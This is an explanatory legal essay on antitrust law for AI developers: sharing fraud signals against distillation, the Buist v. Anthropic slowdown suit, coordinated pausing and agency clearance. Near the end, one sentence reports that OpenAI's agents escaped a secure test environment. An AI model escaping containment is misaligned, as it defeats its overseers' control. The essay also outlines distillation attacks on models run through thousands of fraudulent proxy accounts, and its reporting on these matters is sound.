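The advertisers who left X were not trying to take its business, but the American dress designers who organized a boycott in the 1930s were targeting competitors, manufacturers who copied their dresses and sold the copies for less. Frontier developers now have a similar complaint about Chinese companies that train cheaper models on the output of American ones, and three large American developers have started sharing information to catch them. The designers lost in the Supreme Court even though the justices were prepared to assume that copying was illegal, so the developers cannot count on the copiers' misconduct to excuse them if they do more than exchange facts.

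### Red cards and white cards

The Fashion Originators' Guild of America had 176 members that made women's clothes. In 1936 they sold more than 38% of the country's women's garments with a wholesale price of $6.75 or more, and more than 60% of those at $10.75 or more. Neither patent nor copyright law protected their designs. The members called copying "style piracy" and considered it immoral.

The Guild pressured the shops that stocked the copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because Guild members threatened to stop supplying them. The Guild sent manufacturers white cards naming the cooperating shops and red cards naming the rest, and manufacturers were not to sell to any shop on a red card. It employed people to search shops for copies and ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It also audited its members'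 books and fined those who broke the rules. One fine was $1,500, and the Guild announced that the next would be $5,000. Some textile makers joined in by selling fabric only to dress manufacturers who sold only to cooperating shops.

The FTC ordered the Guild to stop, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941).

### Why it did not matter that copying was wrong

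The Guild argued that its boycott only stopped unfair competition, in which copyists had no right to engage. Justice Hugo Black replied that whether copying a dress was a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, depended on each state's law. Even if every state made it a tort, he wrote, that would not justify the designers "in combining together to regulate and restrain interstate commerce".

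If copying had been a tort, a designer could have sued the copyist before a neutral judge. The Guild instead set up its own courts, run by the copyists' competitors, and Black objected that it was acting as an "extra-governmental agency". The Guild's penalties also hurt shops that had copied nothing and customers who wanted a cheaper dress. The Indiana dentists' argument about unlicensed dentistry failed in much the same way 45 years later.

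The FTC had declined to hear much of the Guild's evidence that the boycott was good for manufacturers, workers, shops and consumers. Black agreed with that decision. He wrote that the purpose of the boycott was to destroy a competing kind of business, so its reasonableness was no more relevant than the reasonableness of a fixed price. The boycott was illegal even though the FTC had found no price fixing or limits on production.

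In any case, the Guild's other rules would have made it hard to present the boycott as a narrow defense against copying. The Guild forbade members to take part in retail advertising, regulated their discounts, helped set the days for special sales, and barred sales to people who ran shops from their homes.

Courts have since narrowed the per se rule for boycotts, as discussed in the Project Glasswing example, but the Guild would probably still lose because its members controlled something that shops selling copies needed. Most dress shops had to stock some of the members' clothes to stay in business.

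### What the developers say is happening

Developers routinely distill their own models, training smaller and cheaper versions on the originals' outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training another model to reason.

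Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used proxy services, businesses that open large numbers of accounts and resell the access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the distillation requests among ordinary ones.

The alleged scale has grown since then. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. That month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. China's government rejects the accusations, but Reuters found support for the general claim in more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American output,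 according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

The developers' legal position is similar to the designers'. Tech Brew's *AI's biggest rivals unite against China* explains that American copyright law does not protect a model's output, so developers rely on their terms of service. If a customer breaks Anthropic's terms, Anthropic has a claim for breach of contract, but OpenAI does not. The developers also argue that a distilled model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Under the engineers' case, that safety argument would not justify a joint refusal either. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is more plainly wrong than copying a dress from a shop window, but the deception helps the developers defend only the sharing of information, not a joint refusal.

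### What they have shared

On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that violated their terms. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). Anthropic had written in February that it was sharing "technical indicators" with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and that industry partners had seen some of the same culprits on their own platforms.

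The exchange probably builds on the agreement the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the threat information members may share, including possible attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their detection systems. "Possible attackers" could include named customers, but nobody has published evidence that members exchange lists of accounts.

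The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that its members took a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors support a bill to protect such cooperation, quotes the testimony to argue that antitrust law is holding back a useful defense. The testimony also suggests that members have so far kept to conduct with less antitrust risk.

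### Sharing facts about customers

A century-old case about cement is the closest precedent for the exchange. Cement manufacturers let building contractors reserve the cement for a particular job at a maximum price, and contractors paid less if the market price fell. They paid nothing until delivery and could cancel. Some contractors reserved the full amount for one job from several manufacturers. If prices then rose, they could collect far more cheap cement than the job needed, and no manufacturer could detect this alone.

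Nineteen manufacturers therefore reported these contracts to their trade association, which sent inspectors to the building sites and shared their findings with all the members. In 1920 the association identified 1,392 padded contracts, which together included more than 3.5 million barrels of excess cement. Members cancelled about 2 million barrels. The association also circulated monthly lists of customers whose bills were at least two months overdue. The government sued, arguing that the system kept cement off the market and kept prices high.

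The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers, six to three, in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association et al. v. United States* (1925). It held that sellers may share information that helps them avoid fraud if they are "free to act upon or not as they choose", even though most would naturally refuse to deliver once they had it. More than 40% of the excess cement stayed on order after the association had exposed it, which supported the manufacturers' case. The credit lists carried no comments or advice, and the government had not shown that the manufacturers had any understanding about whom to give credit.

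The contractors' scheme looks much like a proxy network, which also spreads its requests so that no single seller sees them all. But the *Cement* decision also allowed the manufacturers to share the prices in these contracts, and developers should not rely on that part. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), the Supreme Court condemned competitors for exchanging the prices they charged particular customers. It distinguished *Cement* because the manufacturers in that case had been protecting themselves from fraud.

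*Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011) applied similar reasoning to Factory 2-U, a discount clothing retailer that went bankrupt. Its suppliers depended on factors, finance companies that buy a manufacturer's unpaid invoices and take the risk that the shop will not pay. When factors would not cover Factory 2-U, manufacturers generally could not sell to it. The bankruptcy trustee alleged that the factors had discussed the company in secret weekly meetings and telephone calls and had conspired to cut its credit. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the dismissal of the case because it saw neither direct evidence of an agreement nor parallel behavior, according to Justia's *Burtch v. Milberg Factors, Inc*. The court reasoned that competitors who share price information usually want to suppress competition, but that sharing information about a customer's credit can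 protect them from a customer who cannot pay, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Burtch v. Milberg Factors, Inc*.

The factors would have lost if they had agreed on the credit itself. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), the Supreme Court held that an agreement among beer wholesalers to stop giving retailers short-term credit was illegal per se, though each wholesaler could lawfully have stopped on its own.

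### From a fraud signal to a promise to block

Alder, the invented developer, has closed 1,000 accounts that it believes belong to a proxy network. It is right about 950. The other 50 belong to lawful customers with unusual habits, such as Juniper, a company that uses models to mark students' essays and asks for a full explanation of every mark. The mistake is realistic because asking a model to explain its grading is a known way to distill it, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that every method it describes also has harmless uses.

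Alder warns Birch and Cedar of possible fraud, telling them that the accounts shared a few payment cards and sent thousands of variations of one prompt. It doesn't name any customers. Birch searches its own records, finds that Juniper fits part of the description, calls the company and keeps it as a customer. The antitrust exposure is very low because each developer makes its own decisions about its customers and the description reveals nothing about prices or release dates. The exposure would be higher if Alder also disclosed the accounts' discounts.

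Alder now sends the names of all 1,000 account holders and its reason for closing each account. *Cement* and *Burtch* still protect the exchange, but a list can also work as a blacklist. In a 1914 case that Black cited against the Guild, lumber retailers had circulated the names of wholesalers who sold directly to the public. The government had no direct proof that the retailers had promised to stop buying from those wholesalers, but the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy because it could see no other purpose in the list. The lumber list named wholesalers for competing with the retailers, whereas the cement makers' lists recorded padded orders and unpaid bills. Alder's list is fairly safe if it records things like false names and stolen cards, but would be much riskier if it recorded which companies were building rival models.

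Birch checks the list and keeps 40 of the 50 lawful customers. Cedar is less careful and keeps 30. At most ten of the 50 lose access to all three developers' models.

**A recommendation to block.** The developers' trade body advises its members to close every account on the list, but leaves the decision to them. An association may give its opinion, as the oil institute did about sucker rods. But the recommendation gives a plaintiff evidence of an invitation to act together, in addition to the list. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and demanded that they restrict how rival cinemas showed their films. Each letter named all eight. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired by going along with the plan, knowing that the chain had invited the others too. The government did not have to prove that they had spoken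 to one another. If Birch and Cedar close all 1,000 accounts the next day without checking any, a court could draw the same conclusion. If Birch keeps its 40 customers, that is good evidence that it decided independently.

If Alder, Birch and Cedar promise to close any account that one of them lists, all 50 lawful customers lose all three models, and the developers have made a group boycott. They can say that 950 of the accounts were fraudulent, but that is the Guild's argument, which the Supreme Court rejected. Their position would also be weaker than if they had agreed to refuse only would-be weapon makers, because refusing distillers is meant to hold back competing models.

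If the court applied the rule of reason, the plaintiff would argue that the developers did not need the promise. Anthropic reported in October that its own new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%. The developers would reply that distillers can move to whichever company has the weakest defenses. This is a reasonable argument for helping each other build better defenses, but it does less to justify cutting off Juniper everywhere because Alder made a mistake.

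The developers would most resemble the Guild if they went on to refuse to supply any cloud company or app maker that offered a distilled model, as the Guild's members refused to sell to dress shops on a red card.

The 1982 statute on harm in foreign markets might make it hard for a Chinese developer to sue over any of this. It would not hinder Juniper, or American customers who could show that they paid more because cheaper models had disappeared.

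### Whether the sharing protects the incumbents

In September a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of trying to suppress competitors, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry has an obvious interest, but some American commentary is nearly as skeptical about motives. Tech Brew argued that the financial threat probably mattered more to the developers than the safety risk, because most Chinese models are free to download and few people would pay for Claude if they could get a copy for nothing.

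The Star reported that US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Part of that loss is money customers saved by using cheaper alternatives, so the estimate doesn't measure harm to the public. Customers could still lose in the long run if developers invested less in new models because others would copy them. The designers made a similar argument about new dresses, and the FTC refused to hear the evidence for it.

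A commercial motive does not make exchanging information illegal. The cement makers plainly gained by keeping cheap cement from contractors in a rising market, and they won their case. Motive matters when a plaintiff tries to prove an agreement. In the coal case, Judge Kernodle counted the investors' economic interest as evidence that they had conspired. Three developers losing sales to the same rivals likewise have a strong shared interest in blocking them.

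The exchange may also give its members an advantage over other American companies. The security agencies named Grok as a target, but its maker, SpaceXAI, does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any start-up. A small developer that never receives the warnings will lose more to distillers than Google does. The Forum says it is working to include more companies, which would reduce that advantage and make a secret understanding harder to keep.

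Ten days after Bloomberg's report, a journalist asked the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, about the developers' exchange. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he would not discuss it specifically but called it "certainly something that we monitor in the AI space". He wanted America to be an AI giant and was open to "creative solutions", but he also wanted to be sure that companies were not breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating. The developers could not take this as approval, but it was not much of a threat either, since the Trump administration promised the same month to help companies coordinate against distillation.

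The agencies have been clearer about a similar problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. That statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and companies remained nervous until Congress passed the cybersecurity statute the following year. Congress did not write that statute with distillation in mind, and when a bill to cover distillation reached Congress in July 2026, the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI.

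## Buist v. Anthropic: the lawsuit over an agreed slowdown

In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their models. Any of the four may lawfully slow down alone, so the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, depends first on whether they agreed to do it together. Developers that warn each other about distillation can each still decide what to do about a suspicious customer, whereas an agreement to slow down would restrict a more important decision, how fast to improve their models.

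### From an essay to a complaint

In June the Anthropic Institute published an essay about AI systems that might design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that it expected to pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. It saw little point in stopping alone because it thought that would mostly change who was in the lead.

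The subscribers say that in July executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. They also say company representatives have met regularly in a working group since then.

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for "industry-wide coordination" on limits to the rate of progress. Within about an hour Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, reposted it with the words "Dario is right". Sam Altman wrote that he agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and connected it to a standards body he had proposed in July. Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged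 AI Slowdown*). On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The subscribers filed their complaint on September 18 in the federal court for Northern California. They are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim only that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, and they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. As of early October, none of the companies had responded and no judge had certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15, and the court had scheduled its first case conference for December 23.

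Price fixers usually meet in secret, but these plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They rely on executives' statements and press reports, not internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They do not need to, because under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* a sincere fear for public safety does not excuse an agreement to compete less.

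### How courts infer an agreement

The plaintiffs' most useful precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit* (1939). A Texas cinema chain wrote to film distributors, asking them to make rival cinemas charge at least 25 cents for an evening showing of a major film and stop showing such films in double bills. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court inferred that they had conspired with one another. It did so partly because each risked losing business if it complied alone, and because complying departed sharply from past practice. The distributors had also failed to call as witnesses the executives who could have denied an agreement.

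Later cases made it harder for plaintiffs to win, at two stages. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerns the first, when a judge decides whether a complaint is strong enough for the plaintiff to demand the defendants' documents. Telephone and internet customers had sued the regional phone companies, which had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw the suit out because the complaint did not make an agreement plausible. Companies that had grown up as regional monopolies might each prefer to stay in their own territories without consulting anyone.

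If a case survives that stage, the defendants can ask for judgment once both sides have collected their evidence. *Matsushita v. Zenith Radio* (1986) sets the standard. American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring for two decades to drive them out by selling at a loss in the United States. The Court applied the *Monsanto* test, which requires evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and added that a theory that makes little economic sense needs stronger evidence. The alleged scheme made little sense to the Court because the companies would have lost money for 20 years with no clear prospect of getting it back.

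The *Buist* theory does not have that problem. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and if all the leading developers slow down, each saves money without losing customers to the others. Amodei wrote in his essay that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

At both stages, plaintiffs who rely on similar behavior need plus factors, the additional facts that Judge Kernodle looked for in the coal case. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court hearing *Buist*, described them in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015) as conduct largely inconsistent with companies acting independently. The guitar makers in that case had adopted rules against advertising below a minimum price, and all of them had attended the same trade association's meetings. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the largest retailer had been pressing each maker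 to adopt such a rule, and the makers had done so over several years, as one would expect if each wanted to please its best customer.

### Statements made in public

Making an agreement in public does not make it lawful. The engineers printed their ban on bidding in a code of ethics, and the Washington trial lawyers announced their boycott. Vague wording does not make an agreement lawful either. In a 1965 case about steel pipe sellers, the Ninth Circuit remarked that "a knowing wink can mean more than words".

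It is hard to tell an acceptance from a comment. In October 2008 the chief executive of AirTran, an airline, told investors that it had not introduced a fee for the first checked bag, mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had not done so. Within three weeks both airlines had announced the fee. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge let the case proceed, so the airlines had to hand over their documents. In 2017 the same court ruled for the airlines because the evidence did not rule out independent decisions, and an appeals court agreed the next year. *Buist* could easily take the same course, with the defendants winning only after years of legal bills.

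The subscribers' best evidence may be the July statement. If competition kept each company from slowing down alone, a company that slows down has probably received some assurance about the others. The Supreme Court drew the same inference about the film distributors. The executives presumably meant to explain why governments should act, but they also described the motive for a conspiracy.

The subscribers' weakest evidence concerns what the companies promised. In *Kendall v. Visa* (2008), the Ninth Circuit expected a complaint to answer basic questions such as who did what, with whom and when. The *Buist* complaint names the people and gives dates, but none of the quoted replies contains a limit on computing power, a release date or a threshold that would stop a training run. "Dario is right" might endorse a worry, a policy proposal or a pact. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety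 coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary that its publisher credits to ChatGPT-5.6, notes that Amodei's plan had three stages and that the call for industry-wide coordination belonged to the second. In his post, Altman committed OpenAI to the first stage. If each company could carry out that stage by itself, he was not agreeing in that post to the part of the plan that the subscribers are suing over.

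The subscribers also rely on what the companies said about antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some of the conversations would need a narrow government waiver of the antitrust rules, and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one before beginning "the work of providing this confidence". The subscribers argue that Amodei's remark proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's proves they went ahead anyway. Amodei's remark is poor evidence of that, because careful companies ask about the law before doing lawful things too. Altman's is more awkward for the defendants, but he was writing about consistent safety requirements, so the work he had in mind may have been testing and disclosure. Under *Twombly*, the defendants could put his whole post before the judge. The complaint in that case quoted a phone company executive saying that entering a neighbor's territory might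 be "a good way to turn a quick dollar", and the Court noted that he had called that business model unsustainable in the same article.

SpaceXAI has the best chance of being dismissed from the case early. Lehane named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as working together, and the July signers came from the same three companies. The quoted evidence against SpaceXAI is little more than Musk's post.

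A public proposal can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told stock analysts what prices it would charge and that it would resume a price war if its competitor did not go along. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude under section 5 of the FTC Act and obtained a settlement in 2006 without showing that the competitor had agreed. Only the FTC could bring such a claim over Amodei's essay. The claim would be harder to make than the one against Valassis, because Amodei did not propose prices and asked the government to take part.

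### Developers that separately ban the same use

Similar acceptable-use policies are legally much safer than a joint slowdown. Most large developers forbid customers to use their models to make weapons, and a customer turned away by all of them might suspect collusion. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), every major film distributor had refused to supply first-run films to a suburban cinema near Baltimore. A jury accepted that each distributor preferred the larger downtown cinemas for its own reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

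Suppose that Alder bans virus research in January, after a customer nearly causes an accident. Birch reads the published ban and copies it word for word in June, and Cedar adopts something similar in November. If a vaccine maker that lost all three suppliers sued, a court would probably dismiss its claim under *Twombly*. All three developers face the same risk of being sued over an epidemic, and Birch may copy a competitor's policy without any agreement, just as a petrol station may match the price across the road.

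The vaccine maker would have a stronger case if all three companies announced the ban in the week after a meeting of their trade body, and each gave up $50 million a year in sales that it had been trying to increase. A judge would then probably let the vaccine maker see the companies' emails. If one of Birch's managers wrote, "We can afford this now that the others have done it", the email would show only that Birch was watching its competitors, which is lawful. If the manager wrote, "We can afford this because the others have promised to do it", the vaccine maker would have proof of an agreement.

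### Slower progress as an output restriction

If the subscribers prove an agreement, they will ask the court to condemn it as an output restriction. The leading case on such restrictions is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sports, limited how many football games could appear on television and how often each college could appear. When two universities sued, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule but still ruled against the NCAA. It held that an open limit on output requires a justification even without a detailed market analysis.

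The NCAA argued that televised games would keep people away from the stadiums. The Court, citing the engineers' case, replied that protecting ticket sales because fans might prefer television conflicted with the basic policy of the Sherman Act. So even if the developers persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, they will have to justify the slowdown on grounds other than the danger of competing.

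The defendants' best argument is that they have not limited output, since subscribers can send as many requests as before at the same price. The subscribers answer that an AI subscription also buys a stream of improvements, so slowing the stream reduces both output and quality. Some authority supports treating an agreement about quality as a restraint. In 1965 a federal appeals court ruled against macaroni makers who had agreed, during a shortage of durum wheat, to use only half durum in their products. But the court treated their agreement as a way to hold down the price of durum, so the case doesn't settle whether an agreement to lower quality would be illegal per se. The government's case against the carmakers over pollution controls was closer to *Buist*, but it ended in a settlement.

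The essay's wording may also matter, because Amodei called for limits on the rate of "unchecked" AI progress. If the companies agreed only that nobody would release a model before testing it, they were setting a safety standard, and a developer that tested faster could still progress faster. If they agreed that capabilities should grow more slowly even after all testing was done, the subscribers' description is accurate. The working group's minutes, if it kept any, would show which they meant.

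### What the subscribers have lost

The Clayton Act gives private plaintiffs two remedies, and the subscribers seek both. To collect damages under section 4, they must already have lost money or property. To get an injunction under section 16, they must show a significant threat of loss. Both remedies also require an antitrust injury, the point on which X lost to the advertisers. The subscribers are better placed than X because they are buyers who say they are getting less for the same price.

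The timing of the suit is a problem for the subscribers. The complaint dates the agreement to September 2026, and developers need months to produce a new model, so nothing the subscribers were using could have become worse because of the agreement by the day they sued. They concede this, but they call their loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge" and argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

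A hypothetical subscriber who pays Alder $20 a month illustrates what the plaintiffs would have to prove. Without a slowdown, Alder would have released a better model on January 1, worth $5 a month more to her at the same price. With the slowdown, it releases the model on March 1. She has lost $10, which would be trebled to $30, but she needs internal schedules to show that Alder had planned a January release. She must also show that the agreement caused the delay. Alder may say that it was short of chips or that the model had failed a test. It might also argue that the two extra months of work made the model more reliable, so that she gained more than she lost. An expert would have to estimate all of this for millions of people who use the model in different ways, and every strong model that one of the four releases in the meantime makes the estimate less convincing.

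The injunction is the more realistic goal, because a threatened loss is easier to prove than an actual one. But a court could hardly order Anthropic to improve Claude at a particular speed. It could forbid the four companies to discuss release dates, computing power or the pace of training. That might satisfy the subscribers, but it would also end most of the working group's plausible uses.

Another group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it forced OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computers. A California federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim, but Microsoft failed to move the dispute into private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

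### Asking the government together

The companies may also claim the antitrust protection for joint lobbying, which the Supreme Court established in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961). In that case, railroads had run a partly deceptive publicity campaign against the truckers who were taking their freight, and it helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Court protected the campaign even if the railroads' only purpose had been to hurt the truckers, because people must be free to tell the government what they want.

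*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to requests made to officials who carry out the law. The miners' union and the large coal companies had asked the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, allegedly because small mines could not afford to pay it. The Court protected the request but held that the union had no protection if it had agreed with the large companies to impose the same wage on the small mines directly.

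The four companies could argue that Amodei's essay and the replies were a campaign for government action, like the railroads' advertisements. Amodei did ask for government help in the essay, and a judge might well agree that nobody can be liable for those passages. The call for developers to coordinate is harder to protect, and Altman's remark about not waiting for legislation suggests that at least part of the work would go ahead without any official decision.

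The subscribers have tried to keep this defense out of the case. They object to a slowdown that begins before anyone in government has approved it. According to Fortune, they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI rules, or even for an antitrust exemption. Jurors may still hear about the lobbying, because a footnote in *Pennington* allows a judge to admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps show the purpose of unprotected conduct.

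### Four ways to pause

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the proposal Felstead examined, explains most fully how a slowdown might work. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work on it and notifies the others, who pause similar work. Researchers then study the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop.

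| Version | What makes a developer stop | What a plaintiff could show |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Parallel conduct |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that all of them use | Linked contracts under which one company's failed test stops another's work |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | An agreement among competitors to restrict output |
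| Legal requirement | A statute | Compliance with the law |

Across the first three versions, the antitrust risk rises as the commitment gets stronger. The fourth version is the most binding but carries the least risk, because developers make the commitment to the government.

Voluntary pausing is the legally safe option but the least useful for reducing AI risk. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

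Price-fixing cartels have the same problem. Each member gains by secretly cutting its price while the others keep theirs high, so a cartel lasts only if its members can detect cheating and respond to it. In the 1990s the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, reported their sales to one another to check that none exceeded its quota, and those reports helped prosecutors. A pause needs comparable arrangements. Anthropic's June essay called for developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped, and for rules on what would start and end a pause and who would decide. The *Buist* complaint lacks those details. An agreement with them would answer every question in *Kendall*, and the inspectors' reports would show who had kept to it.

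Developers can avoid creating this evidence by leaving the terms vague, but vague terms give them little reason to trust each other. A wish to avoid such evidence may explain why the statements of September 12 were so general, although it is equally possible that the executives had agreed on nothing more specific.

### Anthropic's own delay

On November 30 Anthropic slowed down unilaterally. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier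 model for research on capabilities.

On its own, the delay is lawful under *Colgate*, which lets a company decide what to sell and when. Competitors can use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, and customers who want a newer model can buy from them, so the market limits the effect of Anthropic's caution. In the June essay, Anthropic had said it expected to pause if others verifiably did so. The November announcement committed only Anthropic, which makes it legally safer than the essay, even though it reduced output immediately and the essay did not.

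The subscribers will probably cite it anyway. Amodei presented it as the second part of the essay that they call the offer, so they can say that Anthropic is now carrying out the agreement. They would add that a company gives up six weeks in a race only if it expects the others to hold back too. Anthropic can answer that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, so a costly safety decision is less surprising from it than from an ordinary company. OpenAI has a simpler explanation for its own interruptions. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had escaped a secure test environment.

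Anthropic's delay could become evidence of a conspiracy if the company had contact with competitors beforehand. If Amodei told Altman in October that Anthropic would wait until January provided OpenAI did the same, and OpenAI then rescheduled its own training run, the two companies would have an agreement even if neither mentioned it in public. If OpenAI merely read the announcement in December and decided that it could wait too, there would be no agreement. Anthropic could prepare for a dispute over this by keeping a dated record of why it chose six weeks and who took part in the decision. The record would be much less helpful if it showed that Anthropic had first asked the working group whether six weeks was long enough.

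## Advance permission and the 2026 exemption bills

Anthropic did not need permission to delay its next model on its own. If it had wanted OpenAI and Google to promise the same delay, it would have risked the kind of claim that the subscribers make in *Buist v. Anthropic*, and its lawyers would have sought official clearance first. Several forms of clearance already exist, but most restrain only the government, so customers could still sue for triple damages. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would also protect AI developers from customers' lawsuits.

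### Asking the agencies first

A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan before the company carries it out. The company describes the plan, supplies documents if asked, and receives a business review letter stating what the department currently intends to do. The department can change its mind later, although according to its rules it has never prosecuted a company that disclosed everything when making its request. The letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The department also publishes both the request and its answer, which may deter a developer whose request describes an unrepaired weakness in its model.

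These letters usually take months, but the department was much faster during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In April the department told five distributors of medical supplies, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it would not challenge their work with federal emergency officials to bring protective equipment into the country. In July it cleared Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, but not about prices.

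Those companies wanted to get more supplies to patients, whereas developers that agree to a pause want customers to wait. The pandemic letter most like approval of a pause went to the National Pork Producers Council in May 2020. Slaughterhouses had closed, farmers had hogs they could not sell, and the department did not object to the farmers' cooperating on how to kill and dispose of them. But the closures, not an agreement among the farmers, had cut the supply of pork. Alder, Birch and Cedar could reasonably hope for a letter that clears shared safety tests, but they would have much less hope of getting one for a six-month delay.

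The FTC issues advisory opinions, which work similarly. If the commissioners themselves approve a plan, the agency will not sue a company for what it did in good faith before they withdrew approval. An opinion from the FTC's staff does not bind the commissioners, and neither kind binds the Justice Department or private plaintiffs. Asking could also be risky because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, backed the states that sued asset managers over their climate pledges, and he may not be sympathetic to another group of large companies with a joint plan to produce less for the public good.

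Some of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned in November thought such letters were the right tool for AI safety. One wanted "prompt (!)" replies. Another thought a review letter suited the problem well but wished they had more confidence in the people now running the agencies.

### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These explained how officials would analyze joint projects and which ones they would normally leave alone. One "safety zone" covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent companies or groups could do similar work. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se, so the guidelines would never have cleared a pause. They were more useful for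 something like a shared virology test, though the largest developers might have failed both conditions.

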